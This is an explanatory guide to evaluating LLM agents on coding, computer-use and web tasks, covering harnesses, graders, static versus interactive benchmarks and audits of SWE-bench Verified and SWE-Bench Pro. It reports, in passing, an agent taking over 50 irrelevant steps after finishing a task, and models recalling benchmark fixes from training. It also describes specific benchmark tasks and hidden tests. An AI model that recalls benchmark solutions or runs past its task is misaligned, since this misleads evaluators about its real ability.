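# How to evaluate LLM agents on software engineering, operating system control and web tasks

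## The parts of an agent evaluation

A large language model (LLM) on its own takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM inside a program that carries out what the model writes, such as by running a command or clicking a button, and returns the result so the model can write its next step. Commercial agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork now write software, operate desktop applications and browse the web for people. An agent evaluation measures how well an agent does such work by giving it tasks, letting it work, and checking the results.

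According to Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluations of earlier models mainly used one prompt, one response and a rule for grading the response. Agents also need an environment to act in. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2023) provides working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) does the same for a whole desktop computer. Software engineering tasks usually take place in a repository, the folder that holds a project's code. The best-known collection of these tasks is SWE-bench, which consists of real bug reports and requests from Python projects.

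### One task, from goal to grade

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes several complete runs of an early coding agent on SWE-bench tasks. The agent used GPT-4 Turbo, which is long out of date, but evaluators still deal with the same parts of a run.

The task concerns pylint, a program that checks Python code for problems. One of its checks warns about comments marked with tags such as TODO, and users can choose the tags. A user has complained that pylint reports comments tagged "YES" but ignores those tagged "???", although he asked for both.

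The agent starts with the text of this complaint, some instructions and a command prompt. Together these are its first *observation*, the information it receives at a given step. Its first *action* is to create a file called `test.py`. It then writes two comments into the file, one for each tag, and runs pylint. Pylint gives a warning for "YES" but not for "???", so the agent has reproduced the bug.

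Next it looks for the faulty code by searching the repository for `--notes`, the name of the option. This produces an error because the search command relies on the Unix program grep, which interprets a word that begins with dashes as one of its own settings. The model writes that quotation marks will solve this, but it issues the same command and gets the same error. On the third try it drops the dashes, and the search returns 24 matches, nine of them in `misc.py`.

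The agent opens that file and sees the first 100 of its 203 lines. It scrolls down and finds the pattern that pylint uses to recognise tags. The pattern requires a word boundary after the tag, which is a point where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character. There is no such boundary between a question mark and a colon. The agent rewrites the condition so that any non-word character, or the end of the text, may follow the tag. It runs pylint on its test file again, gets both warnings and deletes the file. Its thirteenth action, the command `submit`, ends the run.

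The full record of an attempt, with every observation, action and result, is the *trajectory* (developers also say "transcript" or "trace"). The *grader*, which may be code, another model or a person, decides whether the attempt succeeded. SWE-bench uses code that applies the agent's change to the repository and runs *hidden tests*, which are automatic tests that the agent has not seen. The change in this example passed the hidden tests.

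SWE-bench also includes a *reference solution* for each task, a known correct fix, which here differs slightly from the agent's. The reference allows only a colon, white space or the end of the text after a tag. A comment that begins `# TODO-list` therefore triggers a warning under the agent's version but not under the reference. Since both versions pass, no hidden test can cover such a comment, and the grader marks both as correct. Yang and colleagues note that the agent's pattern may have side effects that the tests miss.

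### What the harness does

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the commands in this run, with a short piece of reasoning before each. The *harness*, which many authors call a scaffold, is the program around the model, and it did most of the rest. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) describes the harness as determining what the model sees, how its actions take effect and when the attempt ends. All three affected the pylint run.

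The harness set the 100-line window. It also shortened the history, keeping the last five observations in full and cutting each older one to a single line. By the time the model wrote its repair, the output of its first pylint run had been reduced to a note that some lines were missing. A different harness could have shown the same model the whole file or the whole history, and the model might have behaved differently.

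The harness also filters the model's output before it reaches the environment. If the model proposes an edit that would break the file's syntax, this harness discards the edit, shows the model the error and prompts it to try again. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) therefore distinguishes what the model proposes from the action that the harness executes. One proposal can lead to several actions or to none.

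Calling `submit` is only one way for a run to end. Yang and colleagues also print a run on the algebra library SymPy in which the agent finds the right file, scrolls through hundreds of lines of it and runs out of budget without submitting anything. Their harness limited spending to four dollars per task and also ended a run after three badly formatted replies in a row. Many evaluations set a *step budget* instead of a spending limit, which is the largest number of actions that an agent may take. Smaller harnesses work similarly. In the one that Gulati (2025) describes in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, a submission or an exhausted limit stops the loop, while a formatting error or a command that takes too long only adds a message to the conversation.

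The *environment* is whatever the agent's actions change, which here is the repository and the machine that holds it, and in other tasks is a desktop or a website. The environment and the criteria for success are both outside the harness. The word "agent" covers the model and the harness together, and Anthropic uses it the same way. In its guide, Anthropic also uses the term "evaluation harness" for the separate software that hands out tasks, records the runs and adds up the grades, but "harness" on its own means the program around the model.

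### The loop in symbols

Researchers usually describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting step by step without a full view of the situation. In a simple form it reads:

$$o_t = \Omega(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid g, o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$$

The letter $t$ counts the steps. At $t = 10$, when the agent repaired pylint, the other symbols stood for the following:

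- $g$ is the goal: the user's complaint and the instructions that came with it.
- $s_t$ is the state of the environment, which takes in every file in the repository. At this step it included the faulty pattern and the agent's own `test.py`.
- $o_t$ is the observation, the part of the state that reaches the agent: a stretch of `misc.py` around line 122. $\Omega$ is the rule that produces an observation from a state.
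- $a_t$ is the action, in this case the edit.
- $\pi$ is the policy, which gives the probability of each possible action in view of the goal and of everything so far. The sign $\sim$ means that the action is a draw from those probabilities, so the same agent may act differently on a second attempt.
- $s_{t+1}$ is the next state, a repository with the new pattern in it, and $T$ is the rule by which an action turns one state into the next.

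If the run ends at step $n$, the trajectory is $\tau = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_n, a_n)$, as in *ClawGym II* (2026). A step budget $B$ requires $n \le B$. The grader is a function $R$ that turns the trajectory, the final state or both into a score between 0 and 1. A *binary score* is 1 if the agent did the whole task and 0 otherwise. A *partial score* gives weighted credit for each checkpoint that the result meets.

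This notation includes the harness in $\pi$. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) likewise treats the policy as determined by the model and harness together. Wang and colleagues separate the two. In their account, one procedure of the harness builds a context $c_t$, the text (and perhaps images) that the model receives; the model $m$ draws its response from $\pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$; a second procedure executes the response and updates the state; and a third checks whether to stop. Their "state" is broader than the one above, since it also contains the history, the agent's plan and the remaining budget. *Continual Learning Exam* keeps the harness's memory separate from the environment's state, which is safer for grading. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but success depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

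The formula makes two simplifications. First, the rule $T$ gives exactly one next state for each action. This holds for WebArena, which describes its sites as deterministic, but not for environments that also change by themselves. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor to OSWorld with much longer tasks, delivers new emails and chat messages while the agent is working, and some of them change what the agent should do. Second, the formula assumes that each step holds one action. Some current harnesses let a model send several tool calls in one step, and *OSWorld 2.0* tests agents in both modes. An agent that batches its calls can take many more actions within a budget of 500 steps, so a step budget is hard to interpret unless the evaluator defines what counts as a step.

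### How the three domains differ

The same loop runs on desktops and websites. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives a typical desktop task from OSWorld: a presentation is open and the instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." In a typical WebArena task, the agent has to look through a shop's order history to find when the user last bought shampoo. The domains differ in the content of $o_t$, $a_t$ and $R$.

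In the table, the *DOM* (Document Object Model) is the tree of elements that a browser uses to draw a page. An *accessibility tree* is a shorter list of what is on the screen, with the role and text of each element. Screen readers for blind people use this kind of list.

| Domain | What the agent sees | What it can do | What the grader inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | The task description, files, terminal output | Search, open and edit files; run programs and tests; submit a change | Whether tests pass on the changed repository |
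| Operating a computer | Screenshots, an accessibility tree, or both | Move and click the mouse, type, press key combinations, wait; declare the task done or impossible | The final state of the machine: files, application settings, databases, elements on the screen |
| Websites | The address, the open tabs, and the page as DOM, accessibility tree or screenshot | Click, type and scroll; switch tabs; go to an address; give an answer | The answer, the address and content of pages, records in the site's database |

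The evaluator's choices within a row also affect how hard the task is. A WebArena agent can identify a button by its coordinates on the screen or by a number that the environment attaches to each element. With numbers, the agent chooses from a list and doesn't have to work out where the button is on the screen. OSWorld agents write short Python programs that move the mouse and press keys, so a single action can contain a loop that repeats a click many times.

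Graders also differ in how much of the run they evaluate. *OSWorld 2.0* scores only the final state. Zhou and colleagues define their grader over all the actions and intermediate states, so it can check a page that the agent visited along the way. A grader that checks only the final state accepts unforeseen routes to the goal, but it can miss harm done on the way.

### What a score belongs to

A result such as the pylint success depends on the agent's tools, the hidden tests and the environment as well as the model, so a leaderboard entry that names only "GPT-4 Turbo" is incomplete. If the search command had accepted leading dashes, the agent would have needed two fewer steps, which can make the difference between passing and failing under a tight budget. The agent's change to the code would have failed if a hidden test for `# TODO-list` had followed the reference solution. In another run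 that Yang and colleagues print, the agent repairs requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, and checks its repair by contacting a public website. Without internet access, that check would have produced an error, and the agent might well have changed code that was already right.

An agent's score depends on the model, the harness, the environment and the grader together. Wang and colleagues call it a property of a model–harness pair, and controlled comparisons have confirmed that changing only the harness can change how models rank. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) treat a score as the output of a pipeline that runs from task construction through trajectory recording to scoring and reporting. A fault at any of these stages can be mistaken for a failure by the agent.

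A score needs a description of its set-up, because changing any part of the set-up may change the score. *OSWorld 2.0*, for example, lists the models and their reasoning settings, the use of screenshots as the only observations, the tool each model acts through, the three-second pause after every action, the 500-step limit, the dated release of the benchmark, and the name of the model that does part of the grading.

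### The decisions an evaluator makes

Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide to AI testing from the country's AI safety institute, puts agents outside its scope. It gives as a reason that they raise further questions of method, among them the reliability of the agent, the design of the scaffold and the configuration of the sandbox, the closed-off machine on which the agent works. In practice an evaluator faces these decisions, roughly in this order:

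1. Whether the question calls for an agent at all. A *static benchmark*, in which the model's answers change nothing that it sees later, costs less and is sometimes enough. An *interactive benchmark* lets actions change the environment.
2. Which tasks to set, and how to build the environment and the grader for them. Repositories, desktops and websites each bring their own difficulties.
3. Whether to test these domains one at a time or with tasks that cross from one to another.
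4. How to check the grader before trusting it, since graders reject some correct attempts and accept some wrong ones.
5. Under what conditions to run the agents: which harness, what budget, how many attempts at each task, and how large a difference between two scores has to be before it means anything.
6. How far the result carries beyond the tasks in the test, to the work that someone actually wants the agent to do.

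## When a fixed question-and-answer test is enough, and when it is not

Running agents is slow and expensive, so an evaluator should first check whether a static benchmark would be enough. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. HumanEval has a model write a short Python function from a description and then runs the function. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a proposal for evaluating agents at scale, describes such tests as standardised, repeatable and easy to compare across models.

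In the notation of the previous section, a static item has one observation $o_1$ and one action $a_1$, and the grader looks only at $a_1$. There is no rule $T$, because the model never sees the result of its answer, so the test leaves out much of an agent's work. A static test of the failed search in the pylint run would have marked the first command wrong and ended there, although the mistake added only two steps to the run.

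An expense claim task in *OSWorld 2.0* has several other features that a static question lacks. A static question usually supplies the information needed to answer it, but here the agent has to find the user's employee details in an old report and trace an order through his email and bank account. A new email changes the task while the agent is working. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to stop and ask a simulated user, who replies from a fixed set of facts.

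Each question in a fixed test ends after one answer, so the test can't show whether an agent stops when it has finished a task. According to *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), another benchmark of long desktop tasks, Claude Opus 5 sometimes completed every part of a task and then took more than 50 irrelevant steps.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, that every step has to be right, and that the steps are independent of one another. The agent then completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step this gives:

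$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74, \qquad 0.99^{318} \approx 0.04$$

An agent takes roughly 30 steps on average in the original OSWorld, while Claude Opus 4.7 averages 318 tool calls in *OSWorld 2.0*. To finish half of the 318-step tasks, the agent would have to get about 99.8% of its steps right. A static test of 500 single steps could hardly distinguish an agent with 99.8% accuracy from one with 99%, since the first would make about one mistake and the second about five.

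Independence is a poor assumption, though, because agents can repair errors. If an agent notices and undoes nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of finishing 318 steps rises from 4% to 73% (ignoring the extra steps for repairs). How much repair to assume is an empirical question. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents spent less than 7% of their budget on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

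Some errors also do more damage than others. Scrolling too far wastes one step, while an email to the wrong person may ruin the task permanently. And errors cluster, because some tasks are harder than others and one misunderstanding can spoil many steps. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of its tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 99%, but it completes about 50% of 318-step tasks, rather than the 4% expected if every step had the same 99% chance of success.

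Even the number of steps, $n$, depends on the errors. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), an assessment of web agents, found that failed tasks took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones for three of the agents it covers, mainly because the agents repeated actions or ran into pop-up windows. The formula shows how small differences per step can become large differences per task, but it cannot reliably convert step accuracy into a success rate.

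### AgentBench, an early interactive benchmark

Researchers began to build interactive tests for language models in large numbers around 2023. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) first appeared that year, and its published version reports results for 29 models across eight environments. Three environments involve code or queries: a Linux terminal, a database and a large knowledge graph. Three are games: a card battle between teams of fish, riddles that the model solves by asking yes-or-no questions, and household chores in a simulated home. The last two are a simulated shop and a set of websites. The average task takes 5 to 35 rounds, depending on the environment.

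The table gives average scores for the ten commercial models and the 19 open models, all with 70 billion parameters or fewer. All scores run from 0 to 100, but in some environments the score is the share of tasks completed and in others it is a partial score. The two columns on the right cover all models together.

| Environment | Commercial models | Open models | Runs that ended normally | Most common other ending |
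|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 21 | 7 | 75% | Task limit, 24% |
| Database | 28 | 9 | 38% | Invalid format, 53% |
| Knowledge graph | 37 | 5 | 30% | Task limit, 68% |
| Card game | 32 | 4 | 51% | Invalid format, 39% |
| Riddles | 10 | 1 | 14% | Task limit, 83% |
| Household chores | 39 | 3 | 13% | Invalid action, 64% |
| Web shopping | 56 | 19 | 55% | Task limit, 28% |
| Web browsing | 18 | 10 | 57% | Task limit, 35% |

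GPT-4 had the best score in six of the eight environments, including household chores, where it scored 78%. Its weighted overall score on the benchmark was 4.01, compared with an average of 2.32 for commercial models and 0.51 for open ones.

Liu and colleagues sort the runs that did not end normally into four categories. "Invalid format" means that the model's reply did not follow the required layout, and "invalid action" means that the reply was correctly laid out but chose an action the environment did not offer. "Task limit exceeded" covers runs in which the model used up its rounds or began repeating itself. "Context limit exceeded" covers runs whose history became too long for the model, which happened only with two old models. A run can also end normally without succeeding. Three quarters of the runs on the terminal tasks ended normally, but even the commercial models averaged only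 21% success.

These categories record how a run stopped, and many of the failures came from models that could not keep to a list of permitted actions. Dong and colleagues later examined 122 genuine failures of more recent agents and instead classified each one by the earliest mistake that caused it. Planning and verification errors, such as stopping too early or repeating a click that had no effect, outnumbered errors in carrying out a sound plan.

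Agent runs have also become longer. AgentBench cut each model's history to about 3,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which would leave about 11 tokens per call in a run of 318 calls. It is therefore of little use for ranking current agents, although its design, with a separate environment and grader for each kind of task, is still common.

### Recorded web pages

AgentBench takes its web-browsing tasks from Mind2Web, a dataset of recordings, and scores them by the share of correct steps. This makes them much closer to a static test than the tasks in its other seven environments.

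*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of tasks that hired workers proposed for 137 real websites and carried out in a browser that recorded everything. The 2,350 tasks that passed checking have an average of 7.3 actions each. For every action, the dataset holds a snapshot of the page, the element the person used and the operation (a click, typing or a choice from a menu). To test a model, the evaluator shows it the task, one snapshot and the correct actions up to that point, and asks for the next action. A step succeeds if the element and the operation both match the recording, and a task succeeds if all its steps do.

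The best model got 52.0% of steps right and completed 5.2% of tasks on websites it had seen in training. If steps were independent, a model with 52% step accuracy would complete under 1% of 7.3-step tasks, so here too, either the errors cluster in some tasks or the successes come from short tasks.

Both numbers depend on one person's recorded route through the site. Someone who wants a cheap flight can use the search form or open a page of special offers, but if the recorded person used the search form, a click on the offers counts as wrong. Deng and colleagues accept equivalent elements on the same page, but acknowledge that other valid routes still count as failures.

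Annotators for *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 2.95 valid actions per step in phone apps. Accepting only the recorded action lowered agents' measured success by up to 16 percentage points. The benchmark's static test accepts every action the annotators listed, and its results match human evaluators' judgments 94.72% of the time.

A test that accepts more actions still doesn't show the agent the results of its own actions. Whatever the model answers in Mind2Web, the next snapshot is the page that the human demonstrator reached, and the history lists the demonstrator's actions as the model's own. MobiBench works the same way. A model that picks the wrong date never sees the wrong list of flights, so the test can't show whether it would have noticed the mistake. Mind2Web's recordings don't contain human mistakes either, because Deng and colleagues removed superfluous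 steps from 187 of them. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that use graphical interfaces, describes this kind of matching as imitation of a path.

### Step accuracy compared with live success

Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, tested the same agents on 90 tasks in Mind2Web's recordings and 90 on the live websites. Where a site had changed too much, they substituted a similar task. A person watched each live run and judged the outcome.

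FLAN-T5-XL is a small model trained on Mind2Web's recordings. SeeAct is the paper's own agent, in which GPT-4V looks at a screenshot, describes the next action and picks the matching element from a list. In the last row, a person finds the element that GPT-4V described. The numbers are percentages of whole tasks completed.

| Agent | Live website | Recording, every step right | Recording, one error allowed |
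|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 8.9 | 4.4 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4 | 13.3 | 1.1 | 12.2 |
| SeeAct | 37.8 | 3.3 | 12.2 |
| SeeAct, person finds the element | 51.1 | 13.3 | 27.8 |

On the recordings, FLAN-T5-XL beat both GPT-4 and the automatic version of SeeAct. On the live sites it came last, completing eight tasks while SeeAct completed 34. A developer who relied on the recordings would have chosen the wrong agent. FLAN-T5-XL had been trained on demonstrations like those in the test, which probably helped it predict the recorded action without making it much better at finishing tasks by other routes.

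These models are old and 90 tasks is a small sample, but newer results support the same conclusion. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) compares the step accuracy of six models on recorded phone tasks with their success on AndroidWorld, where agents operate working apps. Step accuracy accounts for 48% of the variation in live success ($R^2 = 0.48$). Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 56.7% of recorded steps right and completed 13% of the live tasks, while Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking got 54.5% of steps right and completed 52%. A "semi-online" version of the static test raised $R^2$ to 0.62. Six models are too few to estimate either $R^2$ precisely, but the two Qwen models show that similar step accuracy can accompany a fourfold difference in live success.

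Static scores can also be systematically too low. *UItron* (2025) found that its model for operating phones and computers did consistently better in live Chinese phone apps than on recordings of them. The paper attributes this to the chance to explore and recover from errors in a live app, since a single wrong step on a recording fails the whole task.

### What static tests do well

Static tests cost far less to run than agent benchmarks. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one SWE-bench Verified task costs $1.19 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about $600 for all 500 tasks. A question from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, costs less than one cent. Static tests mostly need only calls to the model, whereas agent benchmarks also need working repositories, browsers or virtual machines.

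Fixed tests are also easier to repeat and to grade. A recorded page looks the same next year, while a live app may change its layout or show an advertisement. Yangze Liu (2026) points out in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that a question-answering benchmark compares an answer with a reference once, in one function, and that the comparison rarely depends on anything the model did earlier. In an agent benchmark, the grader may start only when the agent ends the run in a particular way. If the agent ends it differently, the software may record a zero for ungraded work.

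A static test is often better for evaluating a single component, such as the ability to locate a button, because everything else stays fixed. Zheng and colleagues used 30 recorded tasks to separate this skill from planning. GPT-4V got 39.1% of steps right when it had to pick the element itself and 61.9% when a person found the element from its description, so much of its difficulty was in finding elements on the page. A live success rate alone would not have shown this. Im and colleagues used recorded phone screens to test the effect of swapping individual parts of the harness, such as the program that turns a screenshot into text. The same model's score ranged from 4.72% to 42.72%.

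### Whether static scores predict agentic ones

If cheap questions ranked models in the same order as expensive tasks, evaluators could often skip the tasks. Studies of this usually report a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. (Spearman's version, $\rho$, uses only the order of the models.)

General-purpose benchmarks are poor predictors of how well a model performs as an agent. *APTBench* (2025) compares tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programs, including MMLU, with SWE-bench Verified and other agent benchmarks, and finds weak and mostly negative correlations. Even tests of a skill that agents need can fail to predict their scores. Agents have to read the long histories they build up, but *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that static tests of reading long texts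 correlate weakly with agentic performance across ten models, and hardly at all for coding and tool use.

Questions written to test agent skills are better predictors of performance on interactive tasks. *AgentVQA* (2026) groups static questions about images by kind of agent work. Its spatial-planning questions rank 12 models in nearly the same order as the physical tasks in SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark ($\rho = 0.895$). This result comes from one well-matched pair of tests and is weak evidence about other areas, such as office software.

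The strongest evidence for static prediction comes from Song and colleagues, who pick individual questions instead of using whole benchmarks. They start with 19 static benchmarks and a group of models whose scores on an agent benchmark are already known. For each question they calculate how closely success on it follows the models' order on the agent benchmark, and how much it contributes to the overall pattern of differences between models. They keep the most useful questions, about 100 in their main example, and fit a weighted sum:

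$$\hat{y}_m = w^{\top} x_m$$

The vector $x_m$ holds model $m$'s scores on the chosen questions, $w$ holds the weights, and $\hat{y}_m$ is the predicted score on the agent benchmark. To test the method, they leave out one of 14 models at a time and predict its score from the rest. Across four agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, the predictions are off by less than four percentage points on average, and $\rho$ is above 0.80. This costs less than 1% as much as a full run.

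This is consistent with the weak correlations for MMLU and similar tests. Strong models get most of the same questions right on a general benchmark, so its average is a poor measure of how they differ, but a selection can keep the few questions that separate them. The method needs existing agentic scores, though, and it may fail for a new model trained differently from the others. It also puts about 15% of model pairs in the wrong order, likely the close pairs, where an evaluator most needs help. A predicted score also comes without a trajectory, so it can't show that an agent deleted a file or failed to ask a question.

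### A rule for choosing

A static test is enough if the claim concerns a single answer or step and everything the model needs fits in the prompt. For example, a static test can show whether a model can find the "Save" button in a screenshot. If the claim is that an agent can finish a job, the evaluator should run the agent in an environment where its mistakes have consequences.

A static test can replace an interactive one during development, when a team wants to compare many versions of a model quickly. The team should first run several models on both tests and check that both rank the models in the same order, then repeat the check when it adopts a new kind of model. For the final choice between two close candidates, it should run both on the real tasks. If an evaluator can use only recorded steps, the test should accept every valid action that annotators can find, and the report should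 call the result step accuracy, because the test does not show whether the agent can finish a task.

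## Evaluating software engineering agents

Software projects already have much of what an agent evaluation needs: code for the agent to change, a public record of reported and fixed bugs, and automatic tests that check whether the code works. SWE-bench turned such records into tasks in 2023, and many later coding benchmarks follow its design. These benchmarks check agents' fixes with tests that developers wrote for their own fixes, a weakness that audits measured in 2026.

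### How a SWE-bench task is built

Each task starts from an *issue*, a bug report or request on the code-hosting site GitHub. A developer has already resolved the issue with a *pull request*, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before merging it into the code. The pull request usually contains new tests as well as the fix. To make a task, the benchmark's makers restore the repository to its state just before the fix and give it to the agent with the issue text. They keep the developer's fix as the reference solution and use the tests to grade the agent's solution.

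OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of hidden tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in. *Regression tests* pass both before and after, and catch a change that breaks something else. Let $r$ be the old repository, $c^*$ the reference solution, and $r + c$ the repository after a change $c$. Then the two sets are:

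$$F = \{t : t \text{ fails on } r \text{ and passes on } r + c^*\}$$

$$P = \{t : t \text{ passes on } r \text{ and on } r + c^*\}$$

An agent's change $c$ scores 1 if $r + c$ passes every test in $F$ and $P$, and 0 otherwise. The definitions of $F$ and $P$ use the reference solution but not the issue, so the tests in $F$ may require something that nobody could infer from the issue alone.

### Tests that require more than the issue states

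Pylint, the code checker from the first section, includes a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user filed an issue because pyreverse ignored type hints, which mark what kind of value a Python variable holds. He wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The developer who fixed this put some of the new code in a function named `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function by name, but the issue doesn't mention it. An agent that produces the diagram the user wanted but gives its function another name causes an import error and scores zero. OpenAI calls such tests *narrow* because they enforce details of one implementation.

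The second example comes from SymPy, the algebra library. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers $x$ that satisfy

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p$$

which means that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. If $a$ is a multiple of $p$, then $x = 0$ is a solution, and a user reported that the function leaves it out. For `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, the result should include 0 but doesn't. An agent can repair this with a small extra check. The original pull request, however, resolved two other issues at the same time and extended the function to values of $p$ that are not prime. The task description contains only the issue about zero, while the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often repaired the bug they had read about and then failed the tests for the other two. OpenAI calls these tests *wide*.

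Both tasks lead to a *false fail*, in which the grader rejects a correct attempt. Tests that check too little cause the opposite error, a *false pass*. For example, in a task from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, the hidden tests cover only the error handling of a new cache, so a cache that never stores anything passes.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had tried to remove such tasks in 2024. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and released 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon reported scores on it with nearly every new model. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

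OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found material flaws in 59.4% of these tasks: 35.5% had narrow tests, 18.8% had wide tests and 5.1% had other problems. This rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model tended to fail. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362. An agent that solved everything except those 82 tasks would score 83.6%. The best scores were therefore already close to the highest that a model could reach without luck or prior knowledge of the fixes.

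Some models did have prior knowledge of the tasks. *Contamination* is a model's exposure to a task or its solution, in training or during the run. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. To check more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or precise details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task from the task's identifier alone.

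These probes show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't measure how much this raised the models' scores. Having seen a task probably helps most when its tests are unfair. If a test requires a name that nobody could guess, a model that remembers the fix will outscore a better programmer who hasn't seen it. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

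### Errors in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro comes from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 repositories in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript, and the fixes often span several files. Each task includes a human-written specification that lists requirements and the names of new functions. This should have prevented failures like the one over `get_annotation`.

In May 2026 the startup Datacurve audited the benchmark's grader. Ten agent configurations attempted each of 30 randomly chosen tasks three times, and a language model independently judged whether each of the 900 attempts was correct. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that the grader accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

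The 24% must be a share of all 900 verdicts, not of the correct solutions alone. The article puts the total error at about 32% of the attempts, and the two error rates add up to 32.5%. If one rate applied only to wrong solutions and the other only to correct ones, the total would be an average of the two and could not exceed 24%. Since some of the attempts were wrong, the grader rejected more than 24% of the correct ones. If 60% of the attempts were truly correct, for example, it would have rejected 40% of those. Datacurve had an interest in this result, since it published the audit together with its own benchmark, and its judge can make mistakes too.

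OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Agents then examined each flagged task in its repository, where they could run the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed every flagged task and counted 249, or 34.1%. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

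Some of the flaws are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space but whose hidden test expects two. OpenAI attributes such errors to building tasks from issues and pull requests, which are part of an often long conversation between developers. The tests in a pull request confirm one specific change. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation.

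### How SWE-Bench Pro V2 repaired the tasks

Scale AI, working with Reflection AI, released a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro in October 2026. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. They used two audits to find invalid tasks.

In the first audit, an AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, without running any code, and a person reviewed the results. This flagged 161 tasks. In the second, four agent configurations attempted every task, and a language model read each failed run to decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of them new. Dan and colleagues point out that some flaws stay hidden until a strong agent's sensible solution fails the tests. One such task, from the security scanner vuls, concerns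 Mac applications whose names the scanner cannot read. Its instructions were to use the name of the application's folder instead, so two configurations reported `Sample.app`. The hidden test checks for `Sample`, because the reference solution drops the `.app` ending.

Twenty-three engineers then judged every flag and checked the repairs, which took 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, 26 of which the audit had wrongly flagged as giving away the solution in their instructions. An evaluator who relied on the agents alone would therefore have altered many sound tasks.

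The engineers' rule for repairs was that if a hidden test checks a behaviour the reference solution adds, the instructions must state that behaviour, but not how the reference solution achieves it. The instructions for the vuls task now say that the ending must be removed, and all five systems in a later comparison solved it, although no earlier configuration had. The engineers did not change tests to match the instructions, since a weaker test would change what the benchmark measures. They discarded tasks whose tests were wrong.

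A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from each new set of instructions alone. The repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This *blind re-implementation* tests for the `get_annotation` problem, because an engineer who can't see the tests would have to guess the function's name if the instructions omitted it. One success doesn't prove that every valid solution passes, because another engineer might have made a different choice and failed.

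The table shows the main flaw in each task that changed. Most of the repairs came from a final review of the whole benchmark after the two audits.

| Main flaw | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The grading software or the container causes wrong results | 228 | 19 |
| The tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
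| The instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
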